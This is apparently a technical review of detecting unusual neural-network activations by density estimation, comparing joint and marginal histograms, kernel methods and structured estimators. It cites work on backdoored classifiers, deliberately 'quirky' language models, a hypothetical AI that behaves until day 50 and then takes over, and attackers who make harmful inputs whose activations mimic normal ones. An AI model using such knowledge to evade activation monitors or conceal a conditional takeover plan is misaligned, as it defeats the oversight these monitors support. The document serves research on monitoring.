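# Detecting unusual neural network activations by density estimation: joint and marginal methods in high dimensions

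## How rarity becomes an anomaly score

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called activations. Each activation is the value of one neuron, or one coordinate of the layer's output, for that input, so a layer with four thousand neurons produces four thousand activations. Density-based anomaly detection uses these vectors to monitor a network while it runs. An engineer records the activations that a set of trusted inputs produces, estimates how common each kind of vector is, and has the monitor flag any later input whose vector would be very rare among those from trusted inputs.

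Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the density. A joint method models all the neurons together and captures how they vary with one another, but the sample it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons unless we assume something about the shape of the distribution. A marginal method models each neuron separately, which takes little data but discards all information about which activations occur together.

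### Why watch the inside of a network

Outputs are easier to inspect than activations, and anyone who knows the right answer can check them. But a model can reach the right answer in the wrong way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that contains a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training and that determines the output whenever a trigger appears in the input. Such a classifier may give the same answer, "airplane", because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it has a checkerboard patch in it.

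*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, builds a research proposal on this gap. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at what a model has worked out internally but does not report. Christiano's example is a machine learning system that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. On trusted inputs, the system predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because it will stay in the vault. On a later input, it may predict exactly the same images because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases. Christiano therefore suggests mechanistic anomaly detection, which means finding the normal reason for the prediction and raising an alarm when the system makes it for a different reason.

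Monitoring a model's inputs is not a substitute for monitoring its activations. ARC distinguishes inputs that are themselves outliers from inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, and either can occur without the other. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2023) of a network that has learned to add. When it receives two numbers larger than any it has seen before, it adds them with its usual algorithm, so only the input is unusual.

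Christiano wants an explanation of the model's normal behaviour in terms of its weights, and a test of whether that explanation still covers a new input. Nobody has such an explanation for a large network, and Erik acknowledges in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Fitting a density to activations is a much cruder substitute. It checks only whether the activations are ones that trusted inputs commonly produce, without explaining how the network produced them. This method assumes that an unusual process leaves a detectable trace in the activations. Keenan and colleagues identify this assumption as common to all methods of this kind.

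### The reference set

The trusted inputs, also called trusted or in-distribution data, form the reference set. This set is the monitor's only definition of "normal", so the choice of inputs matters a good deal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). Their reference set held only Alice-like prompts, with questions from the easiest quarter and just four of the names. The test set held prompts of both kinds, with questions from the hardest quarter and names absent from the reference set. Every test input was therefore somewhat unfamiliar, even when the model reasoned properly, and the detector had to flag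 the change of rule without flagging the change in difficulty.

The size of the reference set also limits the degree of rarity one can recognise. Xu gave Filan the example of a million clean samples. If later inputs come from the same source, a behaviour absent from those samples is unlikely to occur much more often than once in a million, so a monitor can flag every new behaviour and still raise few false alarms. This argument works for a short list of distinct behaviours. But activations are continuous numbers, and a vector of several thousand of them almost never repeats exactly, so practically every input would count as new. One therefore needs a rule for how close a new vector must be to the old ones to count as familiar, and a density provides that rule.

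### From density to score

The simplest density estimate is a histogram. To build one for a single neuron, we record its activations on 1,000 reference inputs, divide their range into bins of width 0.1, and count the inputs in each bin. If 120 inputs fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the density there is their share of the total, 0.12, divided by the bin width, which gives 1.2. If 2 inputs fall in the bin from 1.4 to 1.5, the density there is 0.02. The density of one neuron's activations, ignoring the other neurons, is called a marginal density. The joint density is the density of the whole activation vector, and it is high where many reference vectors are close together in all coordinates at once. A joint histogram therefore needs a bin for every combination of the single-neuron bins, and the number of reference inputs needed to fill them quickly becomes impractical as neurons are added.

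Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point x at which the density of normal data, p(x), is no higher than some threshold. Detectors usually work with a transformed version,

s(x) = −log p(x),

which is the anomaly score. It is high where the density is low. The logarithm changes the scale and leaves the ranking of inputs as it was, so it costs nothing in detection, and it turns products into sums, which will be useful in a moment. With logarithms to base 2 the score comes out in bits. The neuron above scores about −0.3 bits in its common bin and 5.6 bits in its rare one (a density can exceed 1, so a score can be negative; only the order matters).

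To turn scores into alarms, the engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, she ranks the 1,000 reference inputs by score and sets the threshold so that the top 50 lie above it. Preferably, she uses reference inputs that she kept out of the density estimate, since a flexible estimate will make its own training points look more typical than they are. Ruff and colleagues point out that estimating the full density is inefficient if she only needs one threshold. The full density contains the boundary for every possible threshold, and estimating all of them takes more data than estimating one. However, it also provides a ranking, so a human reviewer can start with the strangest input.

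### What independence leaves out

Suppose the neurons are statistically independent, so that knowing the activation of one reveals nothing about any other. The joint density of n neurons is then the product of the marginal densities, and the score becomes a sum with one term per neuron:

−log p(x) = −log p₁(x₁) − log p₂(x₂) − … − log pₙ(xₙ).

Each term needs only a histogram of one neuron. This is the independence assumption, and real neurons do not satisfy it. The error it causes has a compact form. Write c(x) for the ratio of the true joint density to the product of the marginals. Then, with no assumption at all,

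exact joint score = sum of the marginal scores − log c(x).

That last term captures all the dependence between the neurons. Statisticians call c the copula density when they write it as a function of each coordinate's rank within its own marginal distribution. *Anomaly Detection in Presence of Irrelevant Features* (2023) uses this split to fit the marginals first and then a separate model of the copula. *Diffusion and Flow-based Copulas* (2025) gives the same subtraction for the gradients of the log densities. The sum overstates a combination's rarity when c(x) is above 1, meaning the combination is more common than independence would predict, and understates it when c(x) is below 1. The average of log c(x) over normal data is the total correlation, which is zero only if the neurons are independent.

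The sum can fail badly even with two neurons. Suppose each neuron is either on or off, and the reference inputs turn both on half the time and both off half the time. Each neuron is on with probability 0.5, so the product of the marginals is 0.25 for every pattern, including the two that never occur in the reference inputs.

| First neuron, second neuron | True probability | Product of marginals | Exact joint score | Sum of marginal scores |
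|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| off, off | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| on, off | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 2 bits |
| off, on | 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 2 bits |

The pattern "first on, second off" never occurs on trusted inputs, yet its marginal score is 2 bits, the same as for the patterns that do occur. More data would not help, because both marginal histograms are already exact. The joint score for this pattern is infinite only because the example is idealised so that mixed patterns never occur. If each of the two mixed patterns turned up in 0.5% of reference inputs, the joint score would be about 7.6 bits for a mixed pattern and 1.0 bits for a matching one, while the sum of marginals would still be 2 bits for all four.

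Xu used the same arithmetic in his conversation with Filan, with sensors in place of neurons. A camera recognises the diamond's image and a scale recognises its weight. Each sensor is on half the time, so if they were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. Instead, both are on 50% of the time because they share a common cause, the diamond. A joint table of the readings would catch a thief who fooled only the camera, but not one who fooled both sensors, since "on, on" is an ordinary reading. Xu worries about this second case, which is a good reason to look for the common cause inside the predictor as well as in the readings.

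Dependence can also make the sum too high. If ten neurons are exact copies of one another and enter an unusual state on 1% of normal inputs, the exact joint score of that state is 6.6 bits. The sum counts those 6.6 bits ten times and gives 66 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A monitor built on marginals would then raise false alarms on a harmless state that occurs once in a hundred normal inputs.

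### AUROC and FPR95

Comparing detectors requires test inputs labeled as normal or anomalous. Most papers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the two-neuron example, the joint score has an AUROC of 1 against mixed patterns, while the marginal score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives normal and mixed patterns the same score.

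For example, say twenty normal inputs have the scores 1 to 20, and five anomalies have the scores 10.5, 17.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The lowest anomaly scores higher than 10 of the normal inputs, the next higher than 17, the next higher than 19, and the last two higher than all 20. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 86 of the 100 possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

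FPR95 is the detector's error rate on one class at the threshold that gets 95% of the other class right. Benchmarks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the reference set, usually set the threshold to accept 95% of the normal inputs and report the share of anomalies that are also accepted. A "false positive" is then an anomaly accepted as normal, so lower is better. Here the threshold accepts scores up to 19, which includes the anomalies at 10.5 and 17.5, so the FPR95 is 40%. Some papers instead fix the share of anomalies caught. Catching at least 95% of five anomalies means catching all five, which puts the threshold just below 10.5. That flags ten of the twenty normal inputs, an error rate of 50% from the same scores.

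Neither number depends on how common anomalies are, but their frequency matters a lot in deployment. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous and the monitor flags 5% of normal inputs, it raises about 500 false alarms for each anomaly it could catch.

Many weak marginal signals can make a strong detector, provided that they are not copies of one another. In a LessWrong post, Zack constructed two distributions over forty independent coordinates, each of which takes a value from 1 to 4. In the first distribution the four values have probabilities 4/16, 7/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and in the second these probabilities are reversed. Seeing a 2 in a single coordinate favours the first distribution with a probability of only about 0.64, but over forty coordinates the evidence adds up to near certainty. Zack's calculation uses both distributions, whereas an anomaly detector has only the normal one, but the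 evidence still accumulates. If the first distribution is the reference, the score −log p averages about 71 bits on its own points and 92 on points from the second, with standard deviations of roughly 4 and 7. The AUROC rises from 0.64 for one coordinate to above 0.99 for forty.

Johnston and colleagues directly test the idea that motivated Christiano. On some of their questions the correct method and the faulty rule lead to the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. A detector working on activations still told the two apart with an average AUROC of 0.806 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.926 on Mistral 7B. This was easier than live monitoring, because the detector could also use the unlabelled test inputs. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, because in the original version of these datasets a single name marked every normal prompt. When the experimenters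 replaced it with many names, detection on Mistral got worse, or at least no better, on every task but one, which shows that some of the signal had come from the name. Some of the remaining signal may come from the type of name, which the network has to register before it can switch rules, and which is a fact about the input more than about the reasoning.

### Rare and harmful

A density score measures how rare an activation vector is relative to the reference set, not whether it is harmful. Ruff and colleagues give the example of cancer patients who survive for a very long time, which is anomalous but desirable. They also note that one might want to distinguish a dog among cats (a different kind of thing) from a cat of a rare breed (an unusual specimen of the same kind), but that the methods for detecting the two are essentially identical.

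Filan raised the case of an AI system that might run through the same plan every day of its training, "behave until day 50, then take over", and so would be following its usual reasoning on day 50. Xu replied that the check "is it before day 50?" had come out true on every training input, so the first time it came out false should itself count as an anomaly. This would be easy to detect if one neuron carried the result of the check, because its activation would be constant across the reference set and a histogram of that neuron alone would expose the change. But Xu granted that the same rule would also flag a model trained on dates up to 2023 when it first reads the date 2024. No density estimate would distinguish the two events, so somebody has to look at the flagged input to find out which one occurred.

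Harmful inputs can also be common. If the reference set already contains anomalies, as when a machine had begun to wear out before anyone started recording it, the density estimate treats them as normal. An attacker can deliberately aim for the same result. Density methods work best when anomalies are scattered over the space with no preference for the regions that normal data occupy, but an attacker who knows about the monitor has reason to target those regions. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which inputs trigger harmful behaviour while the activations mimic normal patterns, and they abandoned activation-based scores for that reason. A better density estimate doesn't solve this problem. Even without an attacker, an exact density can mislead in high dimensions, as experience with normalising flows (learned models of the joint density) has shown.

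## Joint histograms and tables of activation patterns

A joint histogram requires no assumptions about which neurons depend on each other, so with enough data it would reveal any unusual combination of activations. But for more than a handful of neurons, it requires more data than anyone has.

### How many bins a sample supports

A joint histogram rescales the activations of d neurons so that each lies between 0 and 1, and cuts each axis into bins of width h. Each combination of bins is a cell, a d-dimensional cube of volume h^d, and (1/h)^d cells fill the space. As with a single neuron, the density estimate in a cell is the fraction of the n reference inputs that fall in it, divided by its volume.

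Part of the error in this estimate arises because the histogram is flat within each cell while the true density varies. If the density is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant, it can change across a cell by an amount proportional to h. The squared error from this source, called the squared bias, is therefore proportional to h², and only narrower bins reduce it, not more data.

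The rest of the error comes from chance. A cell with a small probability q receives nq reference inputs on average, with a variance of about nq. Dividing the count by nh^d to get a density divides the variance by n²h^(2d), which leaves q/(nh^(2d)). Since q is roughly the density p times the volume h^d, this equals p/(nh^d). The density averages 1 over the unit cube, so the average variance is 1/(nh^d). Ignoring constants, the total is

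squared error ≈ h² + 1/(nh^d).

Narrower bins shrink the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when h^(d+2) = d/(2n), so the best bin width scales as n^(−1/(d+2)) and the squared error as n^(−2/(d+2)). For a single neuron, these rates match the best width of order n^(−1/3) in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University and the squared error of order n^(−2/3) in Breheny's *STA 621*.

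With a million reference inputs, the formulas give the following figures.

| Neurons (d) | Best number of bins per axis | Squared error | Inputs needed for 10 bins per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 10¹² |
| 100 | about 1 | 0.76 | 10¹⁰² |

The last column is 10^(d+2), because there are 10^d cells and each needs about 100 inputs to reduce the variance to the level of the squared bias, 0.01. This exponential growth of the required sample with d is the curse of dimensionality. With one bin per axis, a single cell covers the whole space and every activation vector gets the same score.

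The required sample is even larger when constants are included. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, cite a more careful bound in which the sample needed for an error of ε grows as d^d/ε^(d+2), where d is the number of neurons. For ten neurons, the extra factor d^d is ten billion.

No estimator can improve on these rates without further assumptions about the density. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, showed that the best achievable error in estimating a regression function shrinks as n^(−(p−m)/(2p+d)), and obtained an analogous result for densities. Here p measures how smooth the function is, and m is the order of the derivative being estimated, which is zero for the function itself. A Lipschitz density has p = 1, which gives n^(−1/(2+d)). This is the square root of the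 rate for the histogram's squared error, so the histogram attains the best rate for Lipschitz densities. Assuming more smoothness helps only a little in high dimensions. With p = 2 and a hundred neurons, a million inputs reduce the squared error to 0.59 instead of 0.76.

Huang, Chi and Chen (2026) state in *Breaking the Curse with BAND* that the general rate is informative only if the dimension d grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size n. For a million samples, the natural logarithm is about 14. If d grows in proportion to the logarithm, the error n^(−1/(2+d)) levels off at a constant, however much data is added.

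Bins finer than the optimum can far outnumber the samples. Most bins are then empty and estimation becomes impossible, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin (2011). Giving each of a hundred neurons just two bins produces about 10³⁰ cells, and a million reference inputs can occupy at most a million of them. If activations were spread evenly over the cells, practically every later input would land in an empty one, whether it was normal or not, and the detector would have an AUROC of 0.5. Real activations are not spread evenly, so a table with two bins per neuron can still work.

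### Tables of on/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built such a table for image classifiers, with automated driving in mind. They monitored a layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a natural boundary between the two bins. A neuron counts as on if its output is positive and off otherwise, so each image produces a string of bits, called its activation pattern.

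After training a network, they ran the training images through it again and stored, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. In operation, the monitor looks for each new input's pattern among those stored for the predicted class and raises a warning if it isn't there. If the network mistakes a scooter for a car, the scooter will ideally produce a pattern that no car in the training set did.

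The table records whether a pattern has occurred but not how often, so a pattern that one odd training image produced counts as much as one that a thousand images share. The table is in effect a joint histogram with the threshold set just above zero.

A list of patterns would be slow to search and large to store, so Cheng and colleagues used a binary decision diagram. A lookup starts at the top of this graph and branches left or right on each neuron's bit until it reaches "seen" or "not seen". It takes at most one step per monitored neuron, and patterns with the same ending share branches, which saves space. In practice these diagrams can handle about 200 variables. For wider layers, they monitored only the neurons with the strongest influence on the predicted class, measured by the gradient of the class output with respect to each neuron. In the layer just before the output, this gradient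 is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class output.

The table also needs some tolerance, because a normal input can easily produce a pattern that differs from a stored one by a bit or two. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of bits in which they differ, and the monitor accepts any pattern within a chosen distance of a stored one. If the stored pattern is 001, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 others at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2.

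Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two small networks. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 98.81% accuracy on held-out images, and they monitored all 40 neurons in its last hidden layer. The following counts are their percentages applied to 10,000 held-out images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| Distance allowed | Images that raised a warning | Misclassified images among them | Share of all 119 errors |
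|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

The first row is surprising given the curse of dimensionality. Forty bits allow about a trillion patterns, and MNIST's 60,000 training images can cover at most one in 18 million of them. Yet more than 92% of the held-out images produced a pattern that the monitor had already stored for the predicted class. The neurons evidently vary together so strongly that normal inputs produce only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. This is plausible for the last hidden layer of a network with ten possible answers, where most of the remaining information about the image is its class. It may not hold for an earlier layer or for a language model, where many more distinctions matter at once.

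Allowing a greater distance before warning makes each warning more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses more errors. With the distance to the nearest stored pattern as an anomaly score, the counts imply an AUROC of about 0.82 for separating misclassified digits from correctly classified ones. This is a narrower test than anomaly detection, because every image came from the same source as the training data. Cheng and colleagues also applied the monitor to a system that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but reported no warning rates for it.

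The other network classified German traffic signs with 96.73% accuracy. Its monitor covered only the stop sign and used 21 of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. The share of images that raised a warning fell from 32.92% at distance 0 to 15.0%, 7.08% and 4.58% at distances 1, 2 and 3, while the share of misclassified images among them rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages are all consistent with a set of only 240 images. In that case, warnings fell from 79 to 11, and the misclassified images among them from 8 to 6. Allowing a distance of 3 therefore removed most of the false alarms and missed only two more errors, but with so few errors the result could easily have been different.

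Tolerance also loses some of the information that justifies using a joint table. In the earlier example of two neurons that are always on together or off together, a monitor with distance 0 rejects the mixed patterns. At distance 1 it accepts all four patterns, since "on, off" is one flip away from "on, on". In a layer of 40 neurons less information is lost, but the monitor will still accept an anomaly whose only sign is that two neurons that usually match now differ.

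Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning guarantees that no training image of that class produced the pattern or any other pattern within the chosen distance. They consider this guarantee an advantage over statistical detectors when a regulator has to certify a safety system. But it covers only the novelty of the pattern. In the first row of the MNIST table, 684 of the 766 warnings were for digits that the network had classified correctly.

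Later monitors kept the table but changed what it stored. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record which of several intervals an activation falls in, rather than only whether it is positive. The monitor also stores every pattern that a training input could produce under a perturbation of limited size, instead of accepting a fixed number of flipped bits, so perturbations of a training input within that limit cannot set off an alarm.

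According to the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), the Hamming distance loses its physical meaning when a neuron has more than one bit. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four successive intervals, the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 are further apart but differ in only one. The overview also describes monitors that compare binary patterns directly, without decision diagrams, and count the bits that differ. This is very fast on ordinary hardware. One team from industry and academia used such patterns in out-of-distribution detectors that were state of the art at the time. Other monitors drop the joint table and store only the range of each neuron.

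### Kernel densities and surprise adequacy

A table treats all activations in a bin alike, whether they lie just inside its edge or far from it. Kernel density estimation avoids bins. It places a bump, usually a Gaussian, over every reference vector, and the estimated density at a new point is the average height of all the bumps there. A new vector near many reference vectors gets a high density, and one far from all of them gets a density close to zero. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, plays the same role as the bin width. If it is too narrow, the estimate follows the sample too closely, and if it is too wide, the estimate loses detail.

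Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, applied this estimate to activations. They wanted a way to choose test inputs for neural networks, on the view that a good test set should run from inputs much like the training data to very unfamiliar ones. Earlier measures counted how many neurons had passed some threshold, which says little about a single input. Kim and colleagues instead define the surprise of an input x as

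surprise(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) = (1/n) × the sum over i of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)).

In this formula, a(x) is the vector of activations for the new input, a(xᵢ) is the vector for the i-th training input, n is the number of training inputs and K is the Gaussian bump. The formula is the anomaly score −log p with a kernel estimate in place of p. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues compare the new input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class, because an image may be ordinary overall but very unusual for a picture of a cat.

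Kernel density estimates don't use bins, but they still suffer from the curse of dimensionality. *Nonparametric autoregressive estimation of probability distributions with parallel gradient boosting* (2026) gives their squared error as n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for a density of smoothness s, the rate that Stone found to be optimal. Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth by the standard Scott's rule, which makes each bump n^(−1/(d+4)) times as wide as the spread of the data in each direction. For a class in their image datasets, with about 5,000 training inputs, the bump is 0.18 standard deviations wide for one neuron, 0.54 for ten and 0.92 for a hundred. At a hundred neurons, each bump is nearly as wide as the whole cloud of reference vectors, so the estimate loses most of the finer structure that a joint density is meant to capture.

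The method also takes more computation than a decision diagram, which needs one step per neuron, because the kernel sum compares each new vector with every stored training vector of its class. Kim and colleagues therefore used one layer at a time. They report that scoring on all the neurons at once was infeasible because of a loss of numerical precision, even though their networks had only 320 to 2,208 neurons. This is probably because the kernel values become extremely small in high dimensions. By a rough calculation, a Gaussian bump in 2,208 dimensions with about the same spread as the data falls to around 10⁻⁹⁵⁹ of its peak height at a distance typical of two normal inputs, which is too small for standard floating-point numbers to represent. Adding the terms in logarithmic form would avoid the rounding, but the shortage of data would remain.

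To save more computation, they discarded every neuron whose activation had a variance below 10⁻⁵ on the training set (10⁻⁴ in two layers of the larger image network), reasoning that such neurons add little to the estimate. This is reasonable for ranking test images but bad for a safety monitor. It would remove the neuron that triggers the alarm in Xu's "day 50" example, because that neuron's activation never varies on trusted inputs.

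Most of the detection tests used adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues generated them with five attack methods for a five-layer MNIST network and for a twelve-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They fitted a logistic regression to the surprise scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 of each. The regression's only input is one score per image, so it can set a threshold but cannot improve the ranking of the images.

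On MNIST, the score from the first layer had an AUROC of at least 0.98 against all five attacks. The last hidden layer did much worse, with an AUROC of only 0.38 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, so those adversarial images usually looked less surprising than the genuine ones. This is probably because an attack succeeds by giving the image the features of the wrong class, and the monitor then compares it with training images of that class.

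The CIFAR-10 results varied widely between layers. The table also includes Kim and colleagues' alternative score, which does not estimate density. This score is the distance from the new vector to its nearest training vector in the predicted class, divided by the distance from that neighbour to the nearest training vector in any other class.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Kernel score, worst layer | Kernel score, best layer | Distance ratio, best layer |
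|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Basic iterative, version A | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Basic iterative, version B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Saliency map | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The best layer for the kernel score depended on the attack. At one of the later pooling layers, the score detected version B of the basic iterative attack almost perfectly but was close to chance on version A. Someone deploying the monitor wouldn't know which attack to expect, so the best-layer figures are optimistic. The distance ratio did better on three of the five attacks. It could also use all the neurons at once, which gave an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.72 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. So on these networks, a fairly simple comparison of distances was at least competitive with a joint density estimate. None of the attacks was designed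 to evade either score.

The scores partly served their original purpose. Test images with higher surprise were harder for the networks to classify. When Kim and colleagues retrained networks on extra inputs drawn from different ranges of surprise, drawing from the full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 configurations.

### Assumptions that weaken the curse

Stone's rates apply when one assumes only that the density is smooth. A monitor's density estimate could converge faster if activations had additional structure, and statisticians have worked out how much faster for several kinds of structure.

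Vandermeulen and Ledent (2022), in *Beyond Smoothness*, study a compromise between joint and marginal histograms. They assume that the data come from k groups and that, within each group, the coordinates are independent. The density is then a weighted sum of k products:

p(x) = w₁ × (product of the marginals in group 1) + … + wₖ × (product of the marginals in group k).

With k = 1, the model assumes that the neurons are independent. With as many groups as there are cells, it can represent any joint histogram. The two neurons that are always on or off together need only two groups, one for "both on" and one for "both off", and the model then correctly gives the mixed patterns zero probability. For a hundred neurons with ten bins each, a model with 20 groups has about 18,000 free parameters, whereas the full table has 10¹⁰⁰ cells.

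An ordinary histogram of d neurons with b bins per axis needs on the order of b^d samples. Vandermeulen and Ledent prove that the grouped version needs only about bk, or dbk if the dimension is counted. If the true density has this grouped form with Lipschitz marginals, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) (up to logarithms) for any number of neurons, which is the same rate as for a single neuron.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because its constant still depends on the dimension d. The bound for finite samples contains the factor 21 × d × L^((d+3)/12), where L ≥ 2 limits the slope of the marginals. For a hundred neurons and L = 2, this factor is about 800,000, so the bound guarantees nothing useful until n exceeds roughly 5 × 10¹⁷. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem alone gives no reason to expect good estimates from a million inputs.

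The estimators in the proofs are also impractical to compute. For their experiments, Vandermeulen and Ledent used an existing factorisation algorithm and a related model, in which each coordinate has its own list of k possible marginals and a table gives the probability of every combination. That table has k^d entries, so it still grows exponentially with dimension, though more mildly. They fitted the model to samples of 200 from MNIST images and a diabetes dataset, after reducing both to between two and five dimensions. It beat the ordinary histogram in 15 of 16 settings and usually supported more bins per axis. The simpler model with k groups, which has better theoretical results, performed poorly when fitted with the available software.

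Another approach assumes that most pairs of neurons are related only through other neurons. It represents the neurons as points in a graph, with lines between some of them. If removing a set of neurons C cuts every path between sets A and B, then A and B are assumed to be independent given the activations in C. In a chain, for example, each neuron depends on distant neurons only through its neighbours.

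Vandermeulen and colleagues showed that the sample size needed then depends on a property of the graph called resilience, r. This is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every neuron from the graph, when each round removes one neuron from every connected piece that remains. It replaces d in the rate, which becomes n^(−1/(r+2)). A chain of seven neurons takes three rounds. The first removes the middle neuron, the second removes the middle of each remaining group of three, and the third removes the four that are left. Independent neurons take one round. If every neuron is connected to every other, each round removes only one neuron, so r = d and the rate does not improve.

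Under this theorem, estimating the density of a chain of 1,023 neurons is about as hard as estimating a density in ten unrestricted dimensions. That is a large reduction, but the table above shows that ten dimensions are already too many for a detailed histogram. The required sample size also again depends on the number of neurons through a constant factor, r × d^(r/2+1), which is about 10¹⁹ for this chain. The same rate holds even if the graph is unknown, as long as one knows an upper limit on its resilience.

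A month later, in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024), Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam found a better rate under a stronger assumption. The rate depends on r, the size of the largest clique, which is the largest set of points in which every pair is connected. For a chain of any length, r is 2. The best possible rate is n^(−1/(2+r)), but the estimator that attains it is computationally intractable. Neural networks can attain n^(−1/(4+r)) if the density is positive everywhere.

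Their main example is images. They argue that a greyscale CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, can be modelled as a grid whose largest clique has nine pixels. (A corollary in the paper gives n^(−1/9) as the neural networks' rate for this grid, but the general formula gives n^(−1/13) for a clique of nine.) The evidence is a set of scatterplots for 100 images, in which two pixels a few columns apart look almost unrelated once the value of a pixel next to one of them is fixed. Scatterplots of a few pixel pairs are weak evidence for an assumption about the whole joint density. The condition that the density be positive everywhere is also awkward for a monitor, since the combinations that matter most are those that normal inputs never or almost never produce.

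It is even less clear that neurons resemble pixels. Nearby pixels usually show parts of the same object, so a grid is a sensible guess at their graph. The neurons of a fully connected layer have no such arrangement, and each takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Much of their dependence presumably comes from causes outside the layer, such as the topic of a sentence. Such hidden causes are a serious problem for the graph approach. If one neuron drives all the others, the graph is a star with a resilience of at most 2. If the same cause lies outside the activation vector, each neuron carries some information about it that the others lack, so in general every pair of neurons is connected. The model with k groups suits this case better, because each group can represent one state of the hidden cause.

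Chakraborty and Dunson (2026), in *Factor-Assisted Density Estimation*, assume that a few hidden factors generate many observed coordinates. They estimate the value of each factor for each data point and apply a kernel density to those few values. With enough coordinates, this works as well as observing the factors themselves. High dimension helps here because each additional coordinate is another noisy reading of the same factors. But the number of factors has to be small. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam cite an estimate that ImageNet photographs vary in 25 to 40 independent ways. By the formula at the start of this section, a million inputs support fewer than two bins per axis even in 25 dimensions.

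Recent work has also produced practical estimators. Huang and colleagues order the coordinates and predict the bin of each from the bins of those before it, using regression methods that select a few relevant predictors. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the joint probability. If each coordinate depends directly on at most s others, the error is of order d × n^(−1/(3+s)), apart from minor factors. The total number of coordinates, d, no longer appears in the exponent but still multiplies the bound. With a hundred neurons that each depend on two others, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹⁰. The method was competitive with normalising flows and other density models on synthetic data and monthly US economic series. For densities that split into factors of at most d* variables each, *CINDES* (2025) reaches the optimal rate with d* in place of d, which improves on the neural-network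 rate that Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam had obtained.

The experiments in this literature use reduced images, medical records, economic series and simulated data, so they provide little direct evidence about activations. It would be straightforward to fit one of these models to the activations of a reference set and compare its AUROC with that of the marginal histograms. Showing that the assumed structure is correct would be harder. *Nonparametric autoregressive estimation of probability distributions with parallel gradient boosting* warns that a finite sample may not be enough to check such an assumption. If a model wrongly leaves out the connection between two neurons, it will miss the same anomalies as two separate histograms.

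## One- and two-dimensional histograms on the same data

A simple compromise between one histogram per neuron and a single joint histogram is to build a two-dimensional histogram for every pair of neurons. One outlier detector uses single histograms, and a later one adds the pairs. Both have results on the same 17 datasets, so we can check whether the pairs help. The detectors are meant for tables in which each row is a record, such as a patient or a payment, and each column is a measurement called a feature. A feature corresponds to one neuron's activation.

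### The histogram-based outlier score

Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, built a detector for cases where speed matters more than precision. HBOS makes one histogram per feature, with either fixed-width or equal-count bins. Fixed-width bins divide the range of values into k equal intervals. Equal-count bins each hold N/k successive values from the sorted list of N values. The bars for equal-count bins all have the same area, so wider bars are lower.

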